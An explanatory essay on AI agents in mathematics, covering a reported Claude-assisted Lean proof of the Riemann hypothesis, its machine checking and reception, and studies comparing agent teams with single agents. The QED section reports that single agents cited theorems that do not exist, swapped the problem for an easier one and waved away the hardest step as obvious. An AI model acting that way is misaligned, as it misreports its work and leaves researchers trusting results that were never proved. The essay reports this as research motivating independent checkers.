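Claude had already tried and failed to prove the hypothesis that summer. Jarred Sumner, a programmer, posed the problem to an unreleased version of the model. According to Anthropic, Claude first tried about 650 ideas, all of which failed. It then coordinated about 60 sub-agents (agents that another agent starts and directs) for a day and a half and proved a weaker result, that at least 67.25% of the zeros lie on the line. The previous record was about 42%. Human input during the work was mostly encouragement.

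Anthropic puts the output at 31 million tokens, which would cost about $1,550 at the $50 per million used above for Navier–Stokes. One agent writing 40 tokens per second would need about 215 hours to write that much, a tenth of the total time available to 60 agents over a day and a half. Most of the agents were probably waiting or already finished for much of that period.

The paper lists Claude (2026) as its author and credits Sumner with guiding the investigation. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician, Ralph Furman, independently rederived the argument, and Eric Easley organized a Lean version.

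Raising the percentage further would not have proved the hypothesis. There are infinitely many zeros, so even a share of 100% could leave exceptions too sparse to affect the percentage. The paper shows that 67.25% is the best figure its family of estimates can give. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* quotes James Maynard of Oxford, who saw "no pathway" from approaches like this to the hypothesis.

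OpenAI announced no proof from its agents' attempt in September either. A speed-up calculated from the successful six weeks leaves out this failed work.

### From 6 October to 16 November

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note on his website. The note includes a timeline, which he says Claude compiled, with entries running from "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October to "GRH" on 16 November. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that on 20 October Alpöge and Claude were trying various methods, including one that focused on the distribution of primes, and that on 15 November they combined several methods into the decisive step.

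The first and last entries are 41 days apart. The four days before publication were a delay unrelated to the mathematics. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and Alpöge wrote that "there was a constraint to respect". He published the day after trading began.

The timeline starts on the day OpenAI released its own partial result on the hypothesis. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region that narrows higher up the complex plane. OpenAI's model excluded them from a strip of constant width, as Alex Kontorovich explains in a post that Zvi quotes. This means that the error in estimating the number of primes up to x grows at most like x^c for some fixed c below 1. Zeros could still lie off the critical line, but only within a certain distance of it.

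It is unclear whether the strip helped Alpöge. GeekWeek's *Wyścig o milion dolarów z AI. Matematycy wątpią w sens dalszej pracy* (2026) says that his proof develops OpenAI's result, and Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* attributes the "Stepanov determinant" entry to OpenAI. Head Topics instead treats 6 October as the start of Alpöge's own research. His Lean code depends directly only on Lean's standard library, so if the proof uses OpenAI's theorem, it must prove that theorem again. But he could have taken an idea from OpenAI's work. He wrote that he began with two ideas from a simpler setting, one of them "already new and shocking", which could refer to OpenAI's work or to something else. He knew of OpenAI's release, which he called the most significant moment in mathematical history. If it gave him the idea, his six weeks of work also depended on what OpenAI's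 model had found.

### Stepanov's argument and the chain of theta lifts

Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which are number systems where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary way to prove it. His method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation without finding any of them.

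The method is to construct a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. For instance, (x − 3)² has a double zero, or a zero of multiplicity 2, at x = 3, because its derivative is also zero there. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree (its highest power of x), even when a double zero counts twice. So if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

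This is hard to copy for ordinary primes, because multiplicity depends on derivatives and the equivalent would be "something like differentiating whole numbers", as Alpöge put it. His substitute is a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift imitates some of the multiplicity in Stepanov's argument.

Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts to control a weighted count of the primes up to X, or a million if X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The choice looks natural in hindsight, because the multiplicity in Stepanov's argument is also a square root, roughly that of the size of the number system.

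Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the core argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The proof constructs objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. These requirements conflict. For example, a nonzero whole number divisible by 2^100 must be at least 2^100 in size. In the proof, a much more elaborate conflict of this kind leads to the exponent 1/2.

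### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis for most of his life. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told CNN Türk that doing so was his dream, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He then studied the tools he thought he might need, took a doctorate at Princeton and joined Anthropic in 2024.

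Alpöge says he saw how two ideas could work together in the simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. He says Claude then supplied tens of surprising steps, that the length of the chain was itself a surprise, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a footnote in which Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense".

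This account is the only evidence of who did what, because Alpöge hasn't published his prompts, but Claude clearly did not work on its own. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so others can't simply repeat the attempt with the same model.

He hasn't disclosed the number of agents or the computing budget either. GeekWeek reports that researchers think the work could have used millions of dollars' worth of computing. The proof is about 17.4 million lines of Lean. If a line averages 15 tokens, the code alone contains about 260 million tokens, which would cost $13,000 at $50 per million. If the total really was in the millions, nearly all of it paid for the search and for code that Claude threw away. At 40 tokens per second, one agent would need 75 days to write the final code, which is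 longer than the six weeks the work took. Several agents therefore probably worked at once, unless the model ran much faster or a program generated part of the code.

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Alpöge released only the Lean code, which fills 175,187 files and is about seven times the size of Mathlib, the standard mathematics library built by Lean users. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof.

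They could be this quick because nobody had to read the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file and then ran several independent checkers. One accepted the proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. Compiling the files took about 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

Different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers also worked on an inert copy of the files, in case the originals contained code that could interfere with the checking.

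People still had to confirm that the theorem was the real Riemann hypothesis. This was easier than usual because Alpöge and Claude had used the definition already in Mathlib instead of writing their own. Sutherland confirmed that the proof used this definition and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether the theorem could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which would probably have revealed an error in the definition.

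### From 17 million lines to an explanation

Alpöge explained the missing paper by saying that a written version came to more than 250,000 pages of "slop". Three days later he said on X that this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his guess that most of the material is "unnecessary in the end".

The code was much longer than it had to be. Volunteers found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it and the rest builds the tools that argument needs. Deleting everything the theorem didn't use removed only about 8%, but on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version that was 99.6% shorter. Claude wrote all the code while people suggested directions. Sernau's method was to replace each definition with its full content, simplify the resulting long proof and then reintroduce definitions.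 Some parts needed completely new arguments.

A member of the public working on the same task said they had finished about 70% of a short proof when Sernau's came out. They used a single agent, on a $100 ChatGPT subscription. The proof was unfinished, so it isn't a fair comparison with Anthropic's effort, but it suggests that simplifying a known proof may not need many agents.

The first attempts at an explanation for human readers also appeared within days:

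| Version | Length | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof, 20 November | 17.4 million lines | Certified |
| Sernau's readable Lean proof, 25 November | about 300,000 lines | Passed computer checks |
| Sernau's compact Lean proof, 25 November | about 76,000 lines | Passed computer checks |
| Rubinstein's explanation, second version, 22 November | 265 pages | Incomplete |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's explanation | 1,155 pages | No full human review |
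| The rh-lean-roadmap project's explanation | 1,687 pages | No full human review |

AI helped write all three explanations. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and some of his intermediate results still lack a readable proof.

### Releasing a proof before understanding it

Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a New York Times report in which Brian Conrad of Stanford calls it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof he didn't fully understand. Conrad supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who wrote a rival draft, so he isn't a neutral observer, but other mathematicians share the concern. Authors can normally answer questions about their proofs. According to GeekWeek, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the work of understanding now falls on people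 who will get no credit for it.

Alpöge admits that he published "a complete argument before having mastered" much of the mathematics around it. He says the Lean code should settle any doubt about whether the argument is correct. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle*, he has also promised to do his best to understand the argument, explain it and "write it properly".

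The checkers don't rely on the author's understanding, so this is a good answer to anyone who doubts the theorem, but a weaker one to mathematicians who wanted an explanation. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* observes that until recently a proof could convince people only if somebody followed it. Checking a proof and understanding it therefore usually went together. Maynard said that "basically, no one doubted" the hypothesis and that mathematicians really wanted to know why it was true.

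Still, waiting to release the code would probably not have brought an explanation sooner. Rubinstein could start only once the code was public, and he had a 265-page draft within two days. Meanwhile, others would have kept trying to prove a theorem that Alpöge had already proved.

### Alessandro Masullo's 12 years

Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, was one of them. He began looking for a proof in the first year of his doctorate at Stanford and worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, partly because he didn't trust AI systems with his ideas. Conrad had been commenting on the manuscript for months, and the two expected to need about another year, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*.

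Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's 940-page draft. Masullo said that it was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission". Conrad considered the argument credible and without major gaps. But page 522 still has a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI to find problems in the draft. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reported on 30 November that these problems were unresolved.

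Masullo's 12 years were about 107 times as long as Alpöge's 41 days. The ratio is about 1,500 if the baseline is the 167 years the problem was open, but Masullo's time is the better baseline because one person spent it on the problem. If Masullo worked 2,000 hours a year, he put in 24,000 hours. Alpöge put in about 500, or about a fiftieth as many, if he averaged 12 hours a day. Both totals are guesses, and they leave out the agent-hours.

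Even so, the comparison is far from exact. Masullo hasn't finished after 12 years, so his approach will take longer than that if it works, and if it doesn't, there is no human solution time to compare. He was also aiming to prove more than Alpöge did, for a larger family of functions that includes the Dirichlet L-functions. The biggest difficulty is deciding when Alpöge's work began. He spent six weeks on the successful approach, but he had been preparing since at least 2014, about as long as Masullo. Without that preparation, he might not have known what to have Claude work on.

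### The forecasts

Few people expected a proof so soon. Terence Tao suggested 2050 35 days before it appeared. Forecasts on Metaculus pointed to the 2040s in July and to 2035 a week before the proof. According to Understanding AI, skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

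In March, Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between seemingly unrelated areas. He may well have been right, since Alpöge describes the proof as carrying Stepanov's method over to theta lifts, which sounds like such a connection. But the assumption that finding one would take decades was wrong.

Before the proof, bettors gave a 5% chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Afterward, they raised it to more than 50%. Zvi thinks that was an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% was too low.

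## Controlled tests of agent teams

OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for Navier–Stokes, and several agents probably worked on the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody repeated either effort with a single agent for comparison. Researchers have made that comparison on easier tasks, with teams of up to 128 agents. In the broadest of these tests, teams did from 81% better to 70% worse than one agent, depending on the task and how the agents worked together.

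### Four ways to organize agents

The simplest way to use many agents is to have each one work on the whole problem alone, then have a person or program pick the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 3%, 33 attempts would produce at least one success about 63% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things. This method also requires a reliable way to recognize a right answer. Lean can check proofs, but most scientific questions have no comparable checker.

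A second way is to have a coordinator agent divide the task, hand the parts to sub-agents and combine their results. Claude coordinated about 60 sub-agents this way in its failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. A coordinator can catch its sub-agents' mistakes, but all the work passes through it, so it can become a bottleneck.

Agents can also work as peers that send each other messages. In a debate, for instance, they answer separately and then criticize each other's answers. A team of ten has 45 pairs of agents that could exchange messages, and a team of 10,000 has almost 50 million, so the agents in a large team can't all read what the others write.

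In a shared workspace, agents post partial results where others can find them, without addressing a particular agent. AlphaProof Nexus works partly this way, through a common pool of partial proofs. Large efforts often mix several methods. In the Navier–Stokes run, agents exchanged messages within their groups, and OpenAI's staff passed insights between groups.

### Why a fair test fixes the computing

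Four agents may solve more problems than one simply because they use four times as many tokens. A single agent given that many tokens might do just as well, so a test of whether teamwork itself helps has to hold total computation fixed. A team may still be preferable when time is short, since four agents can use the same number of tokens in less time than one.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require a model to connect several facts. They gave the single agent and each team the same limit on "thinking" tokens, the text a model writes to reason before it answers. With 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, the single agent averaged 29% and the best team 37%. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by 42% to 39%. From 500 tokens upwards, the single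 agent was always the best or statistically tied with the best, though at 10,000 tokens its average lead was less than one percentage point.

Tran and Kiela also explain why a single agent should do well. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that members of a team pass on. The team produces M from C, so a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

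I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't add information about the answer and may lose some. An agent that made perfect use of everything in C could therefore do at least as well as one that saw only the messages.

Real models don't make perfect use of what they read. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the text with random tokens, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% a team that worked through the question in steps overtook it. The theorem also has little bearing on mathematics, where a problem usually comes with all the information needed to solve it and the difficulty is in the search. It doesn't establish whether one agent or many would search better.

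### Gains and losses across six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents on a much wider range of work. The latest version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one benchmark and one way of organizing agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now more than a year old.

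The researchers tested a single agent, independent copies of that agent, a coordinator with sub-agents, peer agents that debate, and a hybrid in which a coordinator's sub-agents also communicate with each other. Each setup had the same prompts and tools and averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Success rate of one agent | Change with a coordinator | Change with independent copies |
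|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench | Computer administration and similar tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

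Percentage changes here are relative to the single agent's score. In financial analysis, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 28 percentage points, or 80.8%. Debating peers did better than a coordinator on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across every kind of team and all six benchmarks was −0.3%.

The difference between finance and Minecraft comes mostly from whether the work can be divided. One agent can study a company's official filings while another reads the news and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator can then combine what they find. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall of diorite (a type of stone), the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. The team's coordinator split the same task among three agents, who were to research the recipe,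 check the inventory and do the crafting. The first two jobs didn't need their own agents, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents' messages to each other used up tokens they needed for reasoning.

Independent copies came last on five of the six benchmarks, partly because of how the test was designed. Each copy had a smaller budget than the single agent, and the system joined their answers without comparing or checking them. The study didn't test a much better use of independent copies, which is to run many of them on a theorem and keep any proof that Lean accepts.

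Kim and colleagues also report that independent copies amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

Teams of agents can improve creativity as well as accuracy. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues compared 4,541 ideas from teams of models with 341 from human teams. The model teams' ideas were more creative than the human teams' by 1.5 standard deviations, a very large difference, and also more creative than single agents' ideas. This could be useful at the start of a research project, although a creative idea may still be wrong.

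### The 45% rule

The most quoted result from the 260 configurations is that teams tend to help on tasks where a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and tend to do harm where it succeeds more often. When a single agent already does well, a team has little room to improve on it but still has the overhead of coordination.

The number comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all the results. Two of its terms matter here:

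0.040 × A − 0.236 × P × A

A is the number of agents on a logarithmic scale, and P is the single agent's success rate, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The two terms cancel when P = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which is a success rate of roughly 45%. Adding agents raises the predicted score below that rate and lowers it above that rate.

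On software repair and computer administration, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. This result provides less support than it suggests, because each combination had only 20 tasks, giving a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points, and the final regression uses the same data. The average results for office tasks also contradict the rule: the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and debating peers still did slightly better.

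The regression also has a statistical weakness. Results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other, so 260 configurations on six benchmarks provide much less independent evidence than 260 separate experiments would. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term with both P and A was no longer statistically significant, and without that term there is no threshold. They call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The single agent's success rate still reliably predicted how well a configuration would do, as one would expect.

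*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with another model playing the customer. In each team, one agent talked to the customer and directed the others, a second worked with the database, and a third advised on company policy. A team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent needed in a typical long conversation.

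Yang and Shi obtained 13 valid comparisons from about 7,950 simulated conversations. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. Only two were clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts a team will help, and the team lost those by 13 and 22 percentage points. Without any limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

But the team had a serious design fault. The agent giving the orders couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, so it sometimes asked for tools that didn't exist. The database agent carried out only about 25% of the orders it received exactly as written, far below the 90% that Yang and Shi had set as a condition before the study. A correction raised this to 72% in a small trial, but they didn't repeat the main experiment. The study is good evidence that a poorly connected team can make a capable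 model perform far worse, since one model succeeded 91% of the time alone and 11% as a team. It is much weaker evidence against the 45% rule.

Success rates on open research problems are far below 45%. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the hardest Erdős problems on its first attempts, so the rule would suggest using teams for them. But that extrapolates far beyond the main experiment, in which teams had at most four agents and used 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. OpenAI's agents wrote about 27 million times as much for Navier–Stokes.

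### From eight agents to 128

Studies have found different team sizes at which adding agents stops helping. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of one to eight agents that took turns in a discussion. Each agent read everything the others had written, and after three rounds the first agent gave the final answer. As the group grew, accuracy tended to rise to a peak and then fall with larger models, while with small models it just fell.

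The evidence for an exact peak is weak. In abstract algebra, one model scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Each subject had 17 questions, each run three times, so the fall from 73% to 65% is a difference of four answers out of 51. The models also date from 2024. Still, total token use grew roughly with the square of group size, so the larger groups did worse despite using more computing. This strengthens the case against unstructured discussion.

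Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and found that performance peaked at different team sizes for different models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from more than five under a coordinator. Their fitted formula implies that doubling a team's size roughly triples the number of turns its agents take, so a fixed budget leaves less for each turn.

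Better information sharing can push the limit much higher. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleMAS, a shared workspace that works a little like the web. Agents post short messages about finished work, citing the earlier messages they used. Other agents can search these messages, and each search returns only a few results, with relevant and frequently cited messages first. An agent therefore reads about the same amount per search whether the team has four members or 128.

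With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, the share of Lean theorems proved rose from 24% with one agent to 56% with 16, then levelled off just below 60% as more agents were added. In a different task, finding 20 contradictions planted in a large collection of software manuals, the share found rose with every doubling of agents, from 4% with one to 29% with 16 and 51% with 128. The tasks probably differ because agents can search different parts of the manuals at the same time, while a proof may depend on one idea that extra copies of the same model don't have.

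The larger teams used more tokens, so these figures don't show the effect of team size when total computing is fixed. Qi and colleagues did compare different designs using similar amounts of computing. On software repair, four agents with the shared workspace solved 80% of the tasks, the same as eight independent agents that used nearly twice as many tokens. On web research, the workspace reduced duplicated effort. Eight agents together took 5.4 times as many turns as one agent working alone, so each took about a third fewer turns on average.

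Qi and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit came from communication. On web research, four independent agents scored 38%. Giving each agent a private, searchable store for its own notes raised the score to 47%, and letting the agents read each other's notes raised it to 55%. About half of the improvement therefore came from the agents' own notes rather than from communication.

Making models more capable won't necessarily make them work better together. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that today's best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability when paired up to share work". In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, researchers told eight models to cooperate in a setting where they gave up almost nothing by helping others. The more capable models did not reliably cooperate more.

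### One long run or several short ones

Someone with more computing power can extend one run or start another. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) studied this choice on a task where an AI has to write a program and prove in Lean that it does what it should. Their sequential agent works alone, writing a program and proof, reading Lean's error messages and revising. Their agent team instead splits the proof into smaller goals, which separate agents work on in parallel. If an agent decides that its goal can't be proved, it asks for a change to the program. The system then keeps the finished proofs that still apply.

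With GPT-5 on one of the two benchmarks, extending a single run of a sequential agent worked better than splitting the same computing budget between two independent runs, but only up to about 22 calls to the model. For the team, that threshold was about 1,200 calls, or 55 times as many. The team could keep building on its partial results, while the single agent was more likely to need to start over.

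On the same benchmark, GPT-5 solved fewer tasks with the team (47%) than with 16 independent sequential agents (54%). The team could make up to 1,024 calls per problem, and the sequential agents up to 512. Sequential agents also did better on both benchmarks with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better as a team.

The team's advantage may appear mainly on longer tasks. It used 357 sub-agents to write and verify Heapsort, a well-known method of sorting a list, after people had divided the method into three parts and specified what each should do. Gloeckle and colleagues say their evidence that the team handles such large tasks better is anecdotal.

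### Teams on open mathematics

The tests described so far use tasks with known answers or automatic checks. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a team of agents on open research questions. They asked seven mathematicians for projects that would be publishable if solved and had no solution that the mathematicians knew of. QED solved five of the 18 projects, or 28%, without human guidance during the runs. The experts judged three of the five comparable to work that specialist journals commonly publish. Many of the unsolved projects were well-known problems that mathematicians consider very difficult.

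QED's agents have separate jobs. For hard problems, one writes a plan that breaks the proof into precise steps, another writes the proof, and others check it. If the checks fail, another agent decides whether to repair the proof, revise the plan or start again with a new approach.

An and colleagues separated these jobs because single agents tended to accept their own mistakes when checking their proofs. Agents also cited theorems that didn't exist, changed the problem to an easier one, and dismissed the hardest step as obvious. QED's checkers see the problem and the finished proof but not the reasoning that led to it. In Tran and Kiela's theorem, missing information counts as a loss, but a checker can do better without the reasoning behind a proof if that reasoning would persuade it to accept an error.

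The checkers were strict. In one set-up, they accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts agreed with all 17. With so few cases, the true share of accepted proofs that are wrong could still be as high as about 16%. The result also doesn't show how many correct proofs the checkers rejected.

The full QED system solved 5 of the 18 projects, but this doesn't show how many one agent could have solved with the same model and the same number of tokens. An and colleagues based QED's design on their observations of single agents, but those observations aren't a controlled comparison on the 18 projects.

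Other teams have also produced new mathematics. A pair of AI systems from Peking University settled Anderson's conjecture, a question in algebra, in 80 hours. Agents that shared their work on a forum raised the record for the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 593 to 604. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping, which is 12 in three dimensions. A forum suits this kind of problem because a computer can check a proposed arrangement and the next agent can start from the best one so far. We can't tell from either result what a single agent would have achieved with the same computing.

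### Misleading agreement and failed agents

Working together can also make agents' results less trustworthy, because agents may agree for bad reasons. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Dahlia Shehata and Ming Li, *The bystander effect in multi-agent reasoning*, in which agents under simulated social pressure went along with the group even when they had worked out the right answer themselves.

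In Li and colleagues' tests, larger groups of agents sometimes gave more consistent answers only because they consistently failed. On philosophy questions, one model's accuracy fell as the group grew, then partly recovered with eight agents. After reading the agents' discussions of a question about Aristotle, the researchers concluded that accuracy recovered because many agents repeated the answer the model already favoured from its training. Agreement among copies of one model is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it looks. This matters less for a proof that Lean can check than for an analysis of experimental data, which has no equivalent check.

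A team can also break down when one of its agents stops working. Qi and colleagues tested this on teams searching for contradictions by adding an agent that failed at every step. In ScaleMAS, seven working agents found 19.4% of the contradictions with or without the extra agent. In a rival design, where all agents read everything in a shared context, the share found fell below 1%. That design starts by dividing up the task, and the researchers suspect the failing agent disrupted that step.

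In another test, each agent had a 20% chance of missing each step. The score of a team with a coordinator fell by more than half, because the team couldn't work without the coordinator. ScaleMAS kept working even when agents missed four steps out of five, because its agents don't wait for each other and finished work stays in the shared store.

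## Whether more agents could turn hours into minutes

Suppose 100 agents can solve a problem in three hours. By Amdahl's law, 10,000 agents would solve it in under two minutes only if the work divided perfectly among them, and mathematical work rarely does. Extra agents can still make more attempts at once or work on independent parts of one attempt. Even so, AI has solved a few open problems in about an hour, and not always with a large team of agents.

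### The fastest documented solutions

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture with 64 sub-agents "in just under one hour", according to the announcement reproduced by Kocpc, a technology site. The conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, says that if removing any single edge of a graph never breaks it into more pieces, one can choose loops in the graph that together use each edge exactly twice.

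OpenAI's paper first reduces the problem to graphs where three edges meet at every point. It then gives each edge two of eight labels, so that at any point each label appears on exactly two edges or on none. The edges that share a label therefore form separate loops. Every edge has two labels, so the loops cover it exactly twice.

Fifty years divided by one hour gives a speed-up of about 438,000, although the agents used up to 64 agent-hours. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, Thomas Bloom says the proof is short and "could have been discovered in the 1980s". He traces its main ideas to a 1983 paper that OpenAI didn't cite. He suspects that people tried the obvious labelling, saw it fail and gave up, while the AI kept trying small variations. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Andrew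 Sutherland of MIT suggests another reason, which is that people may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

OpenAI chose the problem, and its staff wrote a long prompt. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* tells the model to assume that a proof exists and to spend at least eight hours before even considering giving up. The instruction to assume a proof exists was also a useful hint, because it kept the agents from looking for a counterexample.

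Another problem took only a little longer without a team. In April 2026 Liam Price, who didn't know the problem's history, gave Erdős problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. The model found a solution in about 80 minutes and wrote it up in another 30, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Terence Tao says that everyone who had tried it "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The raw proof was poor, and the 110 minutes don't include the time experts spent working out what it meant. Price also said that problem 851 had taken more than 20 follow-up prompts and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning.

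The shortest time comes from a meeting in Berkeley in the spring of 2025, where 30 mathematicians tried to write questions that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't answer. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia posed what he called an open question in number theory, suitable for a PhD student, and the model answered it in about ten minutes. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* says that the model did in minutes what would take an expert "weeks or months". The article mentions no expert who was timed on the same questions, so this is an estimate. The participants were supposed to write questions that they could solve themselves, so it isn't clear in what sense Ono's was open. The group eventually found ten questions that the model couldn't answer.

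| Problem | Who chose it | What worked on it | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory question, 2025 | Ken Ono, hoping to defeat the model | o4-mini | about 10 minutes |
| Cycle double cover conjecture | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with 64 sub-agents | just under 1 hour |
| Erdős problem 1196 | Liam Price, from Bloom's list | GPT-5.4 Pro, one prompt | 80 minutes, plus 30 to write it up |
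| Erdős problem 74 | Thomas Bloom, before the test | GPT-6 Astra | 5 to 19 hours in six successful attempts |
| 42-year-old optimization problem | Ernest Ryu | ChatGPT, with Ryu steering | 12 hours over three evenings |

The table shows that agents can solve an open problem within two hours if it has a short proof that people happened to miss. The problems and models differ, so the table isn't evidence that larger teams are faster.

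### "7 years in 30 minutes"

A more dramatic claim circulated in March 2026, that AI had "unlocked 7 years of potential in 30 minutes" in genomics. If the seven years are calendar time, that would be a speed-up of about 123,000 times. *AI Accelerates Genomic Discovery, Unlocking '7 Years of Potential in 30 Minutes'* (Smith, 2026), an AI-generated news item, traces the claim to a post on X by @kimmonismus. The post doesn't name an institution, model, method or result, so nobody can tell what took 30 minutes or what would have taken seven years, and the claim is unsupported.

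A similar claim could still be true of computer predictions. Katie Pollard, who directs a data science institute at Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, says her field can run thousands of experiments on a computer in one day "that would take years in a traditional lab". But these experiments, like AlphaFold, produce predictions rather than measurements.

### The arithmetic of parallel search

Suppose one attempt at a problem takes three hours and succeeds 3% of the time, roughly GPT-6 Astra's rate on Bloom's hardest Erdős problems. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 99 succeeds is 1 − 0.97^99, or about 95%. Running them one after another would take 297 hours, while 99 agents working at the same time would finish in three.

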